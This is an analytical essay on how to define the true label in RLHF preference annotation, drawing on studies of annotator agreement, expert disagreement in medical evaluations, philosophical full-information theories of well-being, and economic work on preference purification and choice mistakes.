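In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne argues that how we should treat a label depends on why the developer asked for it. Annotators may *extend* the developer's judgment, answering as the developer would if it had time to review every pair. They may provide *evidence*, either about a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or about a community's views, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Or they may exercise *authority*, deciding on the public's behalf, which gives the developer a reason to comply even when it disagrees.

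These roles have different implications for gold labels, which a developer treats as correct and uses to test annotators.

| Role | A label is wrong if | Gold labels from the developer | Checks on agreement | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The developer would have chosen the other answer | Define what is right | Useful | Noise |
| Evidence about facts | The facts favor the other answer | Useful if the developer knows the facts | Useful, unless annotators share a misconception | Weak evidence for the other answer |
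| Evidence about a community | It misreports the community's view, or the annotator's own | Out of place | Out of place | Part of the finding |
| Authority | It isn't a reasonable answer to the question | Out of place | Out of place | A claim to weigh fairly |

An annotator can provide evidence about a community by estimating what most people think or by giving their own reaction as one member of a representative sample. They may misjudge what most people think, but they can hardly be wrong about their own reaction.

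Few annotators have authority. Coyne thinks it requires a random or representative sample of the public and a developer that has agreed to accept the result. A contractor hired through a freelancing site meets neither condition, so authority can't be what makes the labels in ordinary preference datasets correct.

Combining the roles often fails. A company that keeps only annotators who agree with it can't also treat them as independent representatives. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because the developer's opinion and the facts are different standards. Coyne allows an exception when the developer wants annotators to follow an outside standard, such as accuracy. The developer's gold labels can then be wrong, because it may be mistaken about which answers are accurate.

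### How early projects described their labels

The researchers who first trained language models on human comparisons were fairly open about wanting annotators to match their own judgment. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), annotators chose the best of four texts, and the company that managed them sometimes checked their work against gold labels from the researchers. A researcher and an annotator made the same choice 44% of the time on one task and 38% on another, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time.

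A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to close this gap in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They wanted a model whose summaries of Reddit posts were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they hired annotators to extend those judgments to more comparisons than they could make themselves. They trained the annotators, gave them regular feedback and fired the lowest performers.

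The annotators ended up agreeing with the researchers 77% of the time, but the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Suppose the researchers did share one standard, and everybody departed from it independently. Each researcher would then have matched the standard on about 84% of pairs, and the annotators on about 90%. In other words, the hired annotators would have applied the researchers' standard better than the researchers did. (The margins of error are wide enough that the two groups may have been equally good.)

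When the researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of them may have noticed details they had missed, or they may have settled on a compromise that none of them had held. A developer who only wants annotators to apply its judgment to more comparisons can use the agreed label in both cases, but the discussion corrected a mistake only in the first.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They screened prospective annotators using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with their own rankings. The average researcher on the 2020 summarization project agreed with colleagues slightly less often than that, though on a different task. The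 screening did not produce an unusually uniform group either. Annotators who passed it agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate group that had skipped it.

Anthropic instead let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The company selected annotators for the quality of their writing rather than their agreement with anyone, and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Coyne therefore classifies the project under evidence.

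Annotators and Anthropic researchers agreed about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. It would be poor if the annotators had been asked to imitate the researchers, but they were not. The comparisons became HH-RLHF, the dataset in which Cleanlab flagged so many labels. Most labels in HH-RLHF have no written rule that determines the right choice.

One of Anthropic's instructions was more definite. Bai and colleagues told annotators that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward only answers that were honest as well as helpful. Annotators still often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work. Those labels broke the instruction, as anyone could confirm by trying the links, though the researchers hadn't expected annotators to do much fact-checking.

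### What a rulebook can settle

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) recommends that anyone collecting labels choose between two approaches. In *descriptive* annotation, people label according to their own beliefs, while in *prescriptive* annotation they apply one belief set out in the guidelines. A researcher studying how views of hate speech differ needs the descriptive kind, and a social media company that wants software to enforce its content policy needs the prescriptive kind.

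To show the difference, they randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What annotators received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
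| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines came close to defining a labeling function for these posts. If they fixed one label for every post, and annotators made errors independently and at the same rate, 93.7% agreement implies a flip rate of about 3%. The same calculation gives 15% for the first group, but that is not a flip rate, because each person was asked how they felt.

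The short definition didn't increase agreement. Röttger and colleagues also found no systematic difference between the posts that divided this group and those that divided the people reporting their feelings, which suggests that both groups relied on their own views. Coyne suspects the same thing happens in preference annotation. An annotator told to look for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers can't tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words. That could explain some of the low agreement in preference data, although nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on chatbot answers.

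Prescriptive annotation makes disagreement easier to interpret. If two annotators disagree, either one of them misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear, and a supervisor can reread the guidelines to find out which. With descriptive annotation, the annotators may hold different beliefs, and there is no specified answer to check their labels against. Written guidelines also let outsiders see which belief a company put into its data, and object to it.

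Checking labels against rules is harder in practice than it needs to be. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which guideline they relied on, and proposes that they should. Suppose a company drops its rule against answers that repeat the user's question. If annotators had recorded the rule behind each choice, the company could find the affected labels and redo only those.

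The correct label for the same pair of answers can change with the developer's instructions, as it did in the InstructGPT project. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". They used different instructions because teaching a model when to refuse raised design questions they wanted to postpone. If a user asked for something potentially dangerous, and one answer complied while the other declined, an annotator would usually have been right to prefer the compliant answer during training and wrong to prefer it in the evaluation.

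### Where the rules are silent or bad

No set of instructions covers every pair of responses. Röttger and colleagues note that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Rules for what makes a good answer have to cover a much wider range of cases.

Stiennon and colleagues asked their annotators to look for six qualities in a summary, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They said there were no "hard and fast rules" for trading these off, and that annotators would learn through practice and feedback. They acknowledged that judging quality involved an "arbitrary decision" about how much length to accept for better coverage. That decision mattered because, for their largest model, differences in length explained about a third of the advantage of training on human feedback over supervised training.

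Suppose one of two summaries includes an extra detail and is ten words longer, and the developer's rules don't cover which is better. Defining the true label as whatever the developer would say if asked often wouldn't give a single answer, because different researchers at the same company would say different things. If they met to decide, they would be making a new rule. An annotator who had chosen the other summary a week earlier would not have broken any rule, though the company might still want to replace the label.

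For borderline cases, the InstructGPT guidelines told annotators to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. The developer's rule in these cases is to follow the annotator's own preference, so two annotators can both obey it and choose different answers. The true label, if there is one, then depends on the annotator as well as the pair of answers.

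Instructions can also be bad. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to reward "epistemic humility", meaning the acknowledgment of uncertainty, and the trained model sometimes hedged unnecessarily. Its answer to a question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed cited too many unpredictable factors and listed several possible outcomes, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. The researchers suspect that their instruction was partly responsible. If so, annotators who preferred hedged answers may have labeled the data correctly under that instruction, and a search for label noise would not have found the problem.

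Developers talk as if their instructions can be wrong, which would be impossible if the instructions defined the correct label. The InstructGPT team revised its instructions during the project as it "developed a better understanding of what we wanted to measure". The researchers were evidently trying to describe a standard they already had in mind, at least vaguely, and their first description could miss it. A developer can check annotators' work against the instructions, but needs some other standard to check the instructions themselves.

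A company may still be entitled to choose the rules. Coyne argues that developers have property rights in their models and a reputation to protect, which favors extension for matters of style. Extension also makes it clear who is responsible when the model causes harm. A company that advertised its annotators as independent judges while quietly overruling them would appear to have given them responsibility that it had in fact kept. These are good reasons to let a company decide that its chatbot should sound neutral, but they don't imply that a user who prefers an excited tone is mistaken.

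### Expert and lay judgments of flawed answers

If the rulebook tells annotators to prefer the accurate answer, they have to know which answer is accurate. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested how well different people can tell. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions, varying the length and the kinds of errors. For a question about dealing with stress, the version with major factual errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and the art of "Floga", which combines flute-playing and yoga.

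The researchers recruited 377 crowd workers and 20 people they call experts. Each expert held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but was not a specialist in the subject of the questions, so the comparison is between crowd workers and a small group of well-educated readers. The experts judged 200 of the 5,280 pairs.

Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side will beat the other. Long answers had about 100 words and short ones about 50.

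| Version | Rating from crowd workers | Rating from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
| Major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 |

The crowd workers' ratings imply that a short correct answer would beat a long one with major errors about 42% of the time, counting ties as half a win, while the experts' ratings imply about 69%. If the true label is the accurate answer, the experts were clearly better at finding it.

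Wu and Aji also asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language, and the results change for helpfulness. Experts rated the long correct answers 229 points above the short ones, a win rate of 79%. Crowd workers rated them only 62 points higher, a win rate of 59%. A developer who regarded a preference for length as an error would have to conclude that the experts made it more often than the crowd workers. The longer answers probably did contain more useful advice, so the experts may have been right, but their skill at spotting false claims doesn't establish that.

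The experts' accuracy ratings also favored the long correct answers, by 140 points, although neither version contained factual errors. Their general impression of an answer may have influenced how they rated its accuracy. Chance could also have contributed, since each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons. The experts also tended to prefer whichever answer appeared second, a bias unrelated to their expertise.

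### Clinicians' preferences and safety scores

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, a much larger study with real specialists, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 26,804 comparisons in which more than 736 clinicians from at least 28 countries chose between answers to medical questions without knowing which model had written them. They conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety.

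The safety scores came from the same clinicians. After comparing two answers, a clinician could score each from −2 (dangerous or seriously misleading) to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. The study therefore measures how closely clinicians' choices match their own scores. It did not follow patients to see which answers caused harm.

Elhassan and colleagues report how often the preferred answer scored lower than the rejected one, and how often it scored no higher, in the 5,168 comparisons with the necessary scores. The remaining columns can be calculated from those two figures.

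| Criterion | Preferred answer scored higher | Equal | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

The paper emphasizes that in 46% of comparisons the preferred answer was no better on harmlessness, but nearly all of these were ties. When the clinician gave the two answers different harmlessness scores, the preferred answer had the higher score 93% of the time. The equivalent figure for accuracy was 97%. The title is therefore misleading about individual pairs, because clinicians who saw a difference in safety usually preferred the answer they considered safer.

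The match may look closer than it is, because a clinician who liked an answer might have scored it generously on everything, as Wu and Aji's experts may have done with longer answers. Independent safety scores from other clinicians would be a better test.

Preferences look like a worse guide to harmlessness when whole models are compared. The most preferred model failed on harmlessness (a score of −1 or −2) in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up and 6.8% for a model near the bottom of the ranking. But the clinicians did not test every model on the same cases, and some models were given far more of the difficult images, such as heart tracings. Elhassan and colleagues warn against using these figures to compare the models directly.

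They also report that "surface" features explain slightly more of the clinicians' choices than safety does. A statistical model that used only length, clarity and completeness had a pseudo-R² of 0.588, where higher values mean a better fit, and one that used only accuracy and harmlessness had 0.551. A model with all the features had 0.731, far less than the sum, so the two groups of features overlap heavily. Completeness is also an odd thing to call a surface feature of medical advice, because an answer about chest pain that leaves out when to call an ambulance is dangerous.

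Finally, the researchers built a "safety-adjusted" ranking by reversing the preference label wherever a clinician preferred one answer but scored the other higher for harmlessness or accuracy. In the comparisons above, that would change at most about 6% of labels. The adjustment treats the scores as the reference standard and the preference as the error, even though both came from the same person. That seems reasonable for a medical chatbot, because a clinician who considers an answer more dangerous should have a very good reason to recommend it. But the researchers still chose to rank safety above everything else the clinician liked about the answer.

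### How often experts disagree

Expert judgment can define the true label only if experts agree or we have a way to choose between them. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers on eight factors after calibrating on a shared rubric. The paper measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all the variation in ratings comes from differences between the answers and near 0 if hardly any does. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers typically treat as the minimum acceptable.

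The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes would matter most. Their disagreements were also systematic, with gaps between raters of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each described a coherent but different clinical philosophy, which led them to rate the same answers differently. The paper argues that recruiting more experts wouldn't resolve this. A larger panel would give a better estimate of the average psychiatrist's view, but not a reason to prefer that average to any one of the three philosophies.

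Preference labels might show less disagreement than these ratings. A psychiatrist who scored every answer one point lower than a colleague would still choose the same answer from each pair. The study had only three raters, which is too few to estimate how common each philosophy is.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found a different pattern in HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. Stable differences between individual physicians were small, and 81.8% of the variance was specific to the case. The odds of physicians disagreeing were about 2.5 times as high when a case lacked information that somebody could have supplied. Medical ambiguity that more information wouldn't have resolved made no detectable difference. Some of these physicians may therefore have been imagining different patients, as the annotators of the PostgreSQL prompt may have imagined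 different users. However, missing information explained only about 3% of the variance. Most of the rest was unexplained, and that unexplained part would include any careless ratings.

Experts can disagree even about facts. In the study by Elhassan and colleagues, clinicians were less consistent with each other when they scored accuracy than when they scored harmlessness.

Experts may be more useful as authors of rules than as annotators. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for how a chatbot should respond to someone showing signs of psychosis. People without expertise in the field then applied the criteria and reached substantial agreement. The three psychiatrists agreed much less, although their task was different and they had a rubric too. As in Röttger's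 experiment, agreement seems to depend more on how much the rules leave open than on who applies them. Different clinicians might still have written different criteria.

### Facts, tastes and knowledge of readers

Expertise is most useful where something other than the expert's opinion makes the label right. Suppose a parent asks how much acetaminophen to give a child who weighs 20 kilograms, and the two answers are 300 milligrams and 3,000 milligrams. The first is a normal dose and the second could damage the child's liver. A pharmacist will recognize this immediately, but the first answer is correct because of the drug's effects, so a panel of pharmacists who overlooked the extra zero would be wrong.

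In some fields we can check the expert's verdict or do without it. A developer can run two programs on the same inputs and see which gives the right output, and proof-checking software can confirm that every step of a formal proof follows. In these fields the expert mainly decides what to check, for instance whether the tests cover the inputs users will enter.

Suppose, though, that both programs work, and one has a comment explaining every line. An experienced programmer may find the comments tedious, while a beginner may need them. The experienced programmer can tell that both programs are correct, but their opinion of the comments seems to be only another person's taste.

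Coyne sorts cases along similar lines. Annotators who judge a dosage should provide evidence about facts, and those who judge whether lyrics are offensive should provide evidence about a community's views. For tone, where there is no fact to find, annotators should extend the developer's preferences. Coyne treats whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer as a matter for authority, even though there is a fact about who won. A single pair can therefore raise two questions: which answer is accurate, and whether the chatbot should answer at all. An expert can settle the first without having any special standing to decide the second.

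Experts' preferences about tone and level of detail deserve some weight, because experts may know what serves readers. A nurse who has explained doses to hundreds of parents might have learned that a long list of warnings makes them overlook the dose. If so, the nurse's preference for the shorter answer is a prediction about readers, which could be tested by observing what happens to them. A parent who prefers the longer answer could then be mistaken, even by their own standards.

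Expert judgment seems able to define the true label in many cases, but the experts need experience with readers as well as knowledge of the subject. A pharmacologist who works in a laboratory may know the correct dose but not how parents read instructions. Experts also have to agree on what it means to serve someone. One psychiatrist might care most about getting a suicidal person to an emergency room tonight, and another about keeping them willing to talk. The two could predict the effects of two answers equally well and still choose different ones.

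## Can informed reflection define the true label?

A parent who prefers the longer of two answers about a child's medicine may be mistaken by their own standards. This suggests a reference standard that relies on neither developers nor experts. On this proposal, a preference label is wrong if the same annotator, comparing the same two answers to the same question, would reverse it given the relevant information, enough time and no errors in reasoning. If the annotator would still be undecided under those conditions, the pair has no true label for that person.

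Suppose 70 of 100 annotators choose A and 30 choose B. After informed reflection, 20 of the 70 would switch to B, and 5 of the 30 would switch to A. The flip rate is then 25%, and the true labels are 55 for A and 45 for B, so correcting every error leaves the annotators more divided. Informed reflection therefore doesn't define a labeling function in the usual sense, because the true label depends on the annotator as well as on the prompt and the answers.

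The proposal is appealing because it allows a label to be wrong without overriding the person who gave it. An Anthropic annotator who chose an answer for its links would probably withdraw that choice after finding that the links didn't work. Someone who read both answers in full and still liked the longer one would have made no mistake, whatever the developer thinks of long answers. The proposal also doesn't require labels to be right more often than wrong. If 80% of annotators would reverse their choice after trying the links, the flip rate for that pair is 80%.

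### Full-information accounts of what is good for a person

Philosophers developed this idea as a theory of well-being. On the simplest version of the theory, whatever a person wants is good for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. On full-information accounts, what is good for her depends instead on what she would want if she knew what the marriage would be like.

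In Richard Brandt's 1979 version, the question is what a person would want after "cognitive psychotherapy". As Velleman explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), this means repeatedly and vividly picturing every fact that could affect the desire. The facts come from current science, publicly accessible evidence and logic. Brandt called the process value-free because nobody tells the person what they ought to want. For an annotator, this might mean reading both answers to the end, checking their claims, and imagining using each one.

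Peter Railton (1986) adds a step by asking what the informed person would want their actual, less informed self to want. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains why this might help. Suppose an uneducated laborer's informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. The informed self's wish to work on a hard problem is little evidence of what would be good for the laborer.

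Preference labels have a mild form of the same difficulty, because an annotator who knows everything relevant may no longer need the answer. Suppose a beginner compares two explanations of compound interest, a formula and a long worked example. Fully informing the beginner would mean teaching them compound interest, and afterwards they might well prefer the formula. On Railton's version, the true label depends instead on which explanation they would then recommend to the beginner they were before the lesson.

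### Whether the informed annotator is still the same person

The philosopher Connie Rosati objected that people may not care what their informed selves want. Reviewing her argument, Norlin (1995) offers the analogy of someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-loving version of them would want it. An informed self might similarly need emotional capacities that the actual person lacks, such as enough empathy to grasp how blunt remarks hurt friends.

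Railton's extra step doesn't fully solve this, because the informed self needs a standard for giving advice. Shemmer considers an informed self with a trained palate, who doesn't recommend an expensive wine, because the actual self would hardly enjoy it. This seemingly sensible advice relies on an idea of what is good for the actual self, which the theory was supposed to define. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent has the same problem, since being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone.

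Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati that a person's ideals are also part of their motivation. An annotator who skims but wishes they were more careful might accept the judgment they would make if they were. Norlin replies that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that require a person to know everything about their options. An account that required a person to know only what they are capable of knowing could avoid those arguments.

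Norlin's reply works for most preference labels. An annotator comparing two answers about removing a stain needs a few facts about stains, and learning them won't change the annotator's character. Rosati's objection is stronger when the answers are about how to live. Shemmer imagines an informed self who has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. If a user asks whether to enter a monastery, an annotator's informed self could favor either answer, depending on whether that self had converted.

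### The order of learning and the choice of facts

Sobel uses the example of a first kiss to show the trouble with learning everything. To know what each of your possible first kisses would be like, you would have to experience them all, but only one could be first. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong discussion of an earlier paper by Sobel, describes two ways around this. The informed person could go through the options in sequence, in which case each would affect how they experience the next, or could forget each option before starting another. If they forget, they might give different verdicts at different times.

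Annotators face a small version of this problem whenever they compare two tellings of the same joke, because they already know the punch line when they reach the second. We could show half the annotators one telling first and half the other. This removes the effect of order from the average, but it doesn't tell us which telling a particular annotator would have preferred if they could have read both fresh. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion replies that a theory of well-being need not rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness need not classify every head. Similarly, we could accept that some annotators have no true label for the two tellings.

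A deeper objection is that somebody has to choose the conditions for reflection. The philosopher David Enoch compares reflection to checking a watch. We change the battery because there is a correct time, which the watch might get wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, a new battery could not make it more accurate. Similarly, if an annotator's preference determines the true label, it is unclear why we should correct the preference first. If we correct it because we already know which answer is better, the annotator's reflection doesn't make the label true.

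Sobel replies that we are trying to get the facts about the options right. Someone who wants an answer because of its sources, when the links are dead, wants the answer as they imagine it. Accurate information lets them respond to the answer as it is, and we don't need to know in advance which answer they will choose.

This is a good reason to tell annotators about dead links, false claims and contradictions in the final paragraph. It gives less guidance about facts outside the text. An annotator might choose differently after learning that the longer answer used ten times as much electricity, or that a company they dislike produced it. Presentation matters too, since a list of side effects and a photograph of one might convey the same fact but affect people very differently. Brandt's requirement of vividness doesn't settle which to show. Whoever chooses the facts and how to present them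 therefore has some influence over the true label.

### Preference purification in economics

Economists have similarly argued about whether to respect choices that depend on irrelevant details. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a common approach that treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without the mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends the approach, calls it preference purification.

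Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious version that uses only choices people have made. They separate the objects that a person chooses between from "ancillary conditions", which may affect the choice but which a planner regards as irrelevant to it. Here is how one annotator might choose between the same two answers under four such conditions:

| Annotator's state | Position of A | Choice |
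|---|---|---|
| Rested | Left | A |
| Rested | Right | A |
| Exhausted | Left | A |
| Exhausted | Right | B |

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks two objects only if the person's choices between them don't vary with the conditions, so at first it gives no ranking here. They suggest deleting "suspect" choices, those made when something impaired the person's ability to attend to or process information. If we delete the two choices the annotator made while exhausted, the annotator prefers A, and the label for B is an error.

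The criterion can also leave a pair without a true label. Suppose a rested annotator chooses A when asked which answer is more helpful and B when asked which they would rather receive. If we treat the wording as an ancillary condition, the choices conflict and neither is suspect, so there is no ranking. This result seems sensible, but it depends on two judgments that don't come from the choices themselves: which conditions are irrelevant, and which impairments are bad enough to disqualify a choice.

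Infante and colleagues doubt that people usually have a consistent preference to recover. In one experiment they discuss, students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between the mug and money valued it at $3.12. Already owning a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but we can't tell from that whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

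They also imagine Joe, who picks whichever of cake or fruit is more prominent on a cafeteria counter. His counterpart, SuperReasoner, has the same feelings as Joe but perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much nicer the cake will taste. But those facts may not settle which is better overall, and if they don't, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is more prominent. Infante and colleagues argue that purification presupposes an "inner rational agent" with complete preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how this agent would arrive at those preferences.

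Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, replies that purification makes sense without an inner agent if we understand rationality as structural rather than procedural, meaning that it concerns how a person's attitudes fit together. This view makes it easier to say that something has gone wrong when an annotator contradicts themselves, but it doesn't identify which label is wrong. An annotator who chose A on Monday and B on Thursday could become consistent by choosing A twice or B twice.

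Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. When several companies sell the same energy at different prices, consumers often fail to pick the cheapest supplier because the tariffs are complicated. We can call this a mistake because the options have an objective ranking by price. Favoring an answer for its links when those links are dead is a similar mistake, because whether a link works is a matter of fact. Choosing between a warm answer and a concise one is more like choosing between cake and fruit. An annotator could know everything about both answers and still have no settled preference.

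### Whether people disown their choices

Leonard Savage, who developed the leading theory of rational choice under uncertainty, once broke one of its axioms himself. The economist Maurice Allais had asked him to choose between gambles like these:

| Situation | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
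| 2 | 11% chance of $500,000 | 10% chance of $2,500,000 |

Many people prefer the safer gamble in the first situation and the riskier one in the second, and so did Savage. He then imagined deciding each gamble by drawing one of 100 numbered tickets. In each situation, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever gamble you choose. According to Savage's sure-thing principle, those tickets shouldn't affect the choice. The safer gamble pays the same on the other 11 tickets in both situations, and so does the riskier one, so the principle implies that you should choose the safer gamble both times or the riskier one both times. Savage changed one of his choices and concluded that he had corrected an error.

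In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would agree. They gave 29 people a version of the problem with imaginary money, showed each person an argument against the pattern they had chosen, and asked them to choose again. The most common response still broke Savage's principle.

Economists later repeated the test with 147 people who could win real money. Before reading an argument, 60 of them broke the principle, and afterwards 61 did. The total barely changed because similar numbers switched in each direction. The 60 who had broken the principle read Savage's argument for it, and 32 of them switched to following it. The 87 who had followed it read Allais's argument for breaking it, and 33 of them switched to breaking it. Some people might have switched without reading any argument, and there was no comparison group to check this. But if the arguments caused much of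 the switching, what a person would choose on reflection depends partly on which argument they read.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tried to avoid suggesting arguments to people. They first asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they wanted each of six rules to make choices for them. One rule was transitivity: if you choose gamble A over B and B over C, you should choose A over C. People wanted the rules about 85% of the time. They were also offered the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A in the same case, and wanted these about 10% of the time.

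The participants then chose between gambles that often lead people to break the rules. Whenever someone broke a rule they had endorsed, the researchers showed them the rule and the choices side by side. The participant could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave the conflict unresolved, and any of these decisions could determine their pay. Nielsen and Rehbeck later ran a shorter version online with 500 people and a single rule, independence, which is closely related to Savage's principle.

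| Endorsed rule | Violations | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, laboratory | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Opposite rules, laboratory | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

The laboratory results support the idea that people can recognize their own choices as mistakes. Participants were much more willing to change their choices to fit a sensible rule than a silly one, so they weren't simply obeying whatever rule was on the screen. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) found something similar when they confronted 596 Cornell students with inconsistencies in their hypothetical decisions about retirement investments. The students became more consistent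 with almost all of the axioms the survey tested.

The online results are less encouraging. People changed their choices to fit independence 31% of the time, and changed them to fit its opposite just as often. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that online participants pay less attention and make noisier decisions. This is a concern for preference data because many annotators also work online. When people with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection broke independence, they changed their choices 36% of the time and dropped the rule 17% of the time. For those with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%, so higher scorers were no more likely to keep the rule than to keep their original choices.

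A refusal to revise isn't good evidence of endorsement either. In a version where it cost $1 to turn down a rule, people left 33% of conflicts unrevised at their first opportunity and 65% at their last, probably because they were getting tired. An annotator who confirms a label at the end of a long review session may also be doing so out of fatigue.

Of the rules Nielsen and Rehbeck studied, the closest to the case of preference labels is consistency, which requires a person who chooses one gamble over another to do so every time. Participants who had endorsed this rule changed their choices to fit it in 79% of 52 violations. So people seem to regard choosing differently between the same two things as a mistake. But the rule permits either gamble, so we can't infer from their endorsement which choice was the mistake.

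The method could work for preference data if annotators endorsed rules that favor one answer, such as "don't choose an answer because of a link that doesn't work". But annotators may endorse an abstract rule without thinking of the cases where they would reject it. For example, an annotator might endorse "prefer the shorter of two accurate answers" in general but reject it after seeing what the shorter answer leaves out. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts Nielsen and Rehbeck's approach with experiments that confront people directly with arguments about their choices.

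### Re-judging explanations in VariErr

The most direct attempt to separate errors from real differences between annotators comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators to label 500 items and explain each label, which produced 1,933 explanations. Each annotator later judged whether every explanation, including their own, was a valid reason for its label, for a total of 7,732 judgments. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which reanalyzes the data, reports that the second round was blind and took place two months after the first.

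A label counts as an error if the people who gave it later reject their own reasons for it, and as legitimate variation if they still accept those reasons, even if everybody else rejects the label. The earlier example was about whether advances in electronics come in waves, given that technological advances generally do. Someone who answered that the general statement left this open, and who still accepts that general truths have exceptions, would have given a valid minority label. Someone who called it a contradiction and can no longer see why would have made an error.

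This is close to the reflection standard, and it has two advantages over asking annotators to defend their labels. Annotators write their reasons when they choose, and they don't know whose reasons they are judging later. In Wu's experiment, people readily justified choices they had been wrongly told were theirs, and blind review removes this pressure to defend a choice as one's own.

The method doesn't remove everything we might call error. An annotator who misunderstands what a contradiction is will probably misunderstand it again two months later and accept the explanation. An annotator can also reject a good explanation because of a lapse in the second round, and the method would then count a correct label as wrong. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used the results to test automatic error detectors. GPT-4 did best but fell short of human performance, so developers could not yet leave error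 detection to software.

For preference labels, we would need to ask annotators to choose again as well as to judge their reasons, because a valid reason for choosing an answer may not be a sufficient one. "A has more detail" could be a good reason to choose A, and "B is easier to follow" an equally good reason to choose B. An annotator who accepts both still has to decide which matters more.

### Revisiting preference labels

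Annotators miss some of the information that is already on the screen. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to record how people read before choosing between two answers. They tended to skip the later part of each answer. They reread a section in 54% of trials, and were more likely to reread the answer they chose than the one they rejected. This rereading looks more like confirming a choice than testing it, though people may also reread an answer because they like it.

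Annotators who read everything may still not check it. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that even experts sometimes judge citations by quick rules of thumb, and recommends clear rubrics or reading assistants that show the relevant passages of the cited sources. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends giving annotators a realistic amount of time, flagging unusually fast annotations for review, and letting annotators say that they are unsure. Wu suggests having them state their criteria before they commit to an answer. These measures bring annotators closer to the conditions for informed reflection, but don't establish what they would choose under those conditions.

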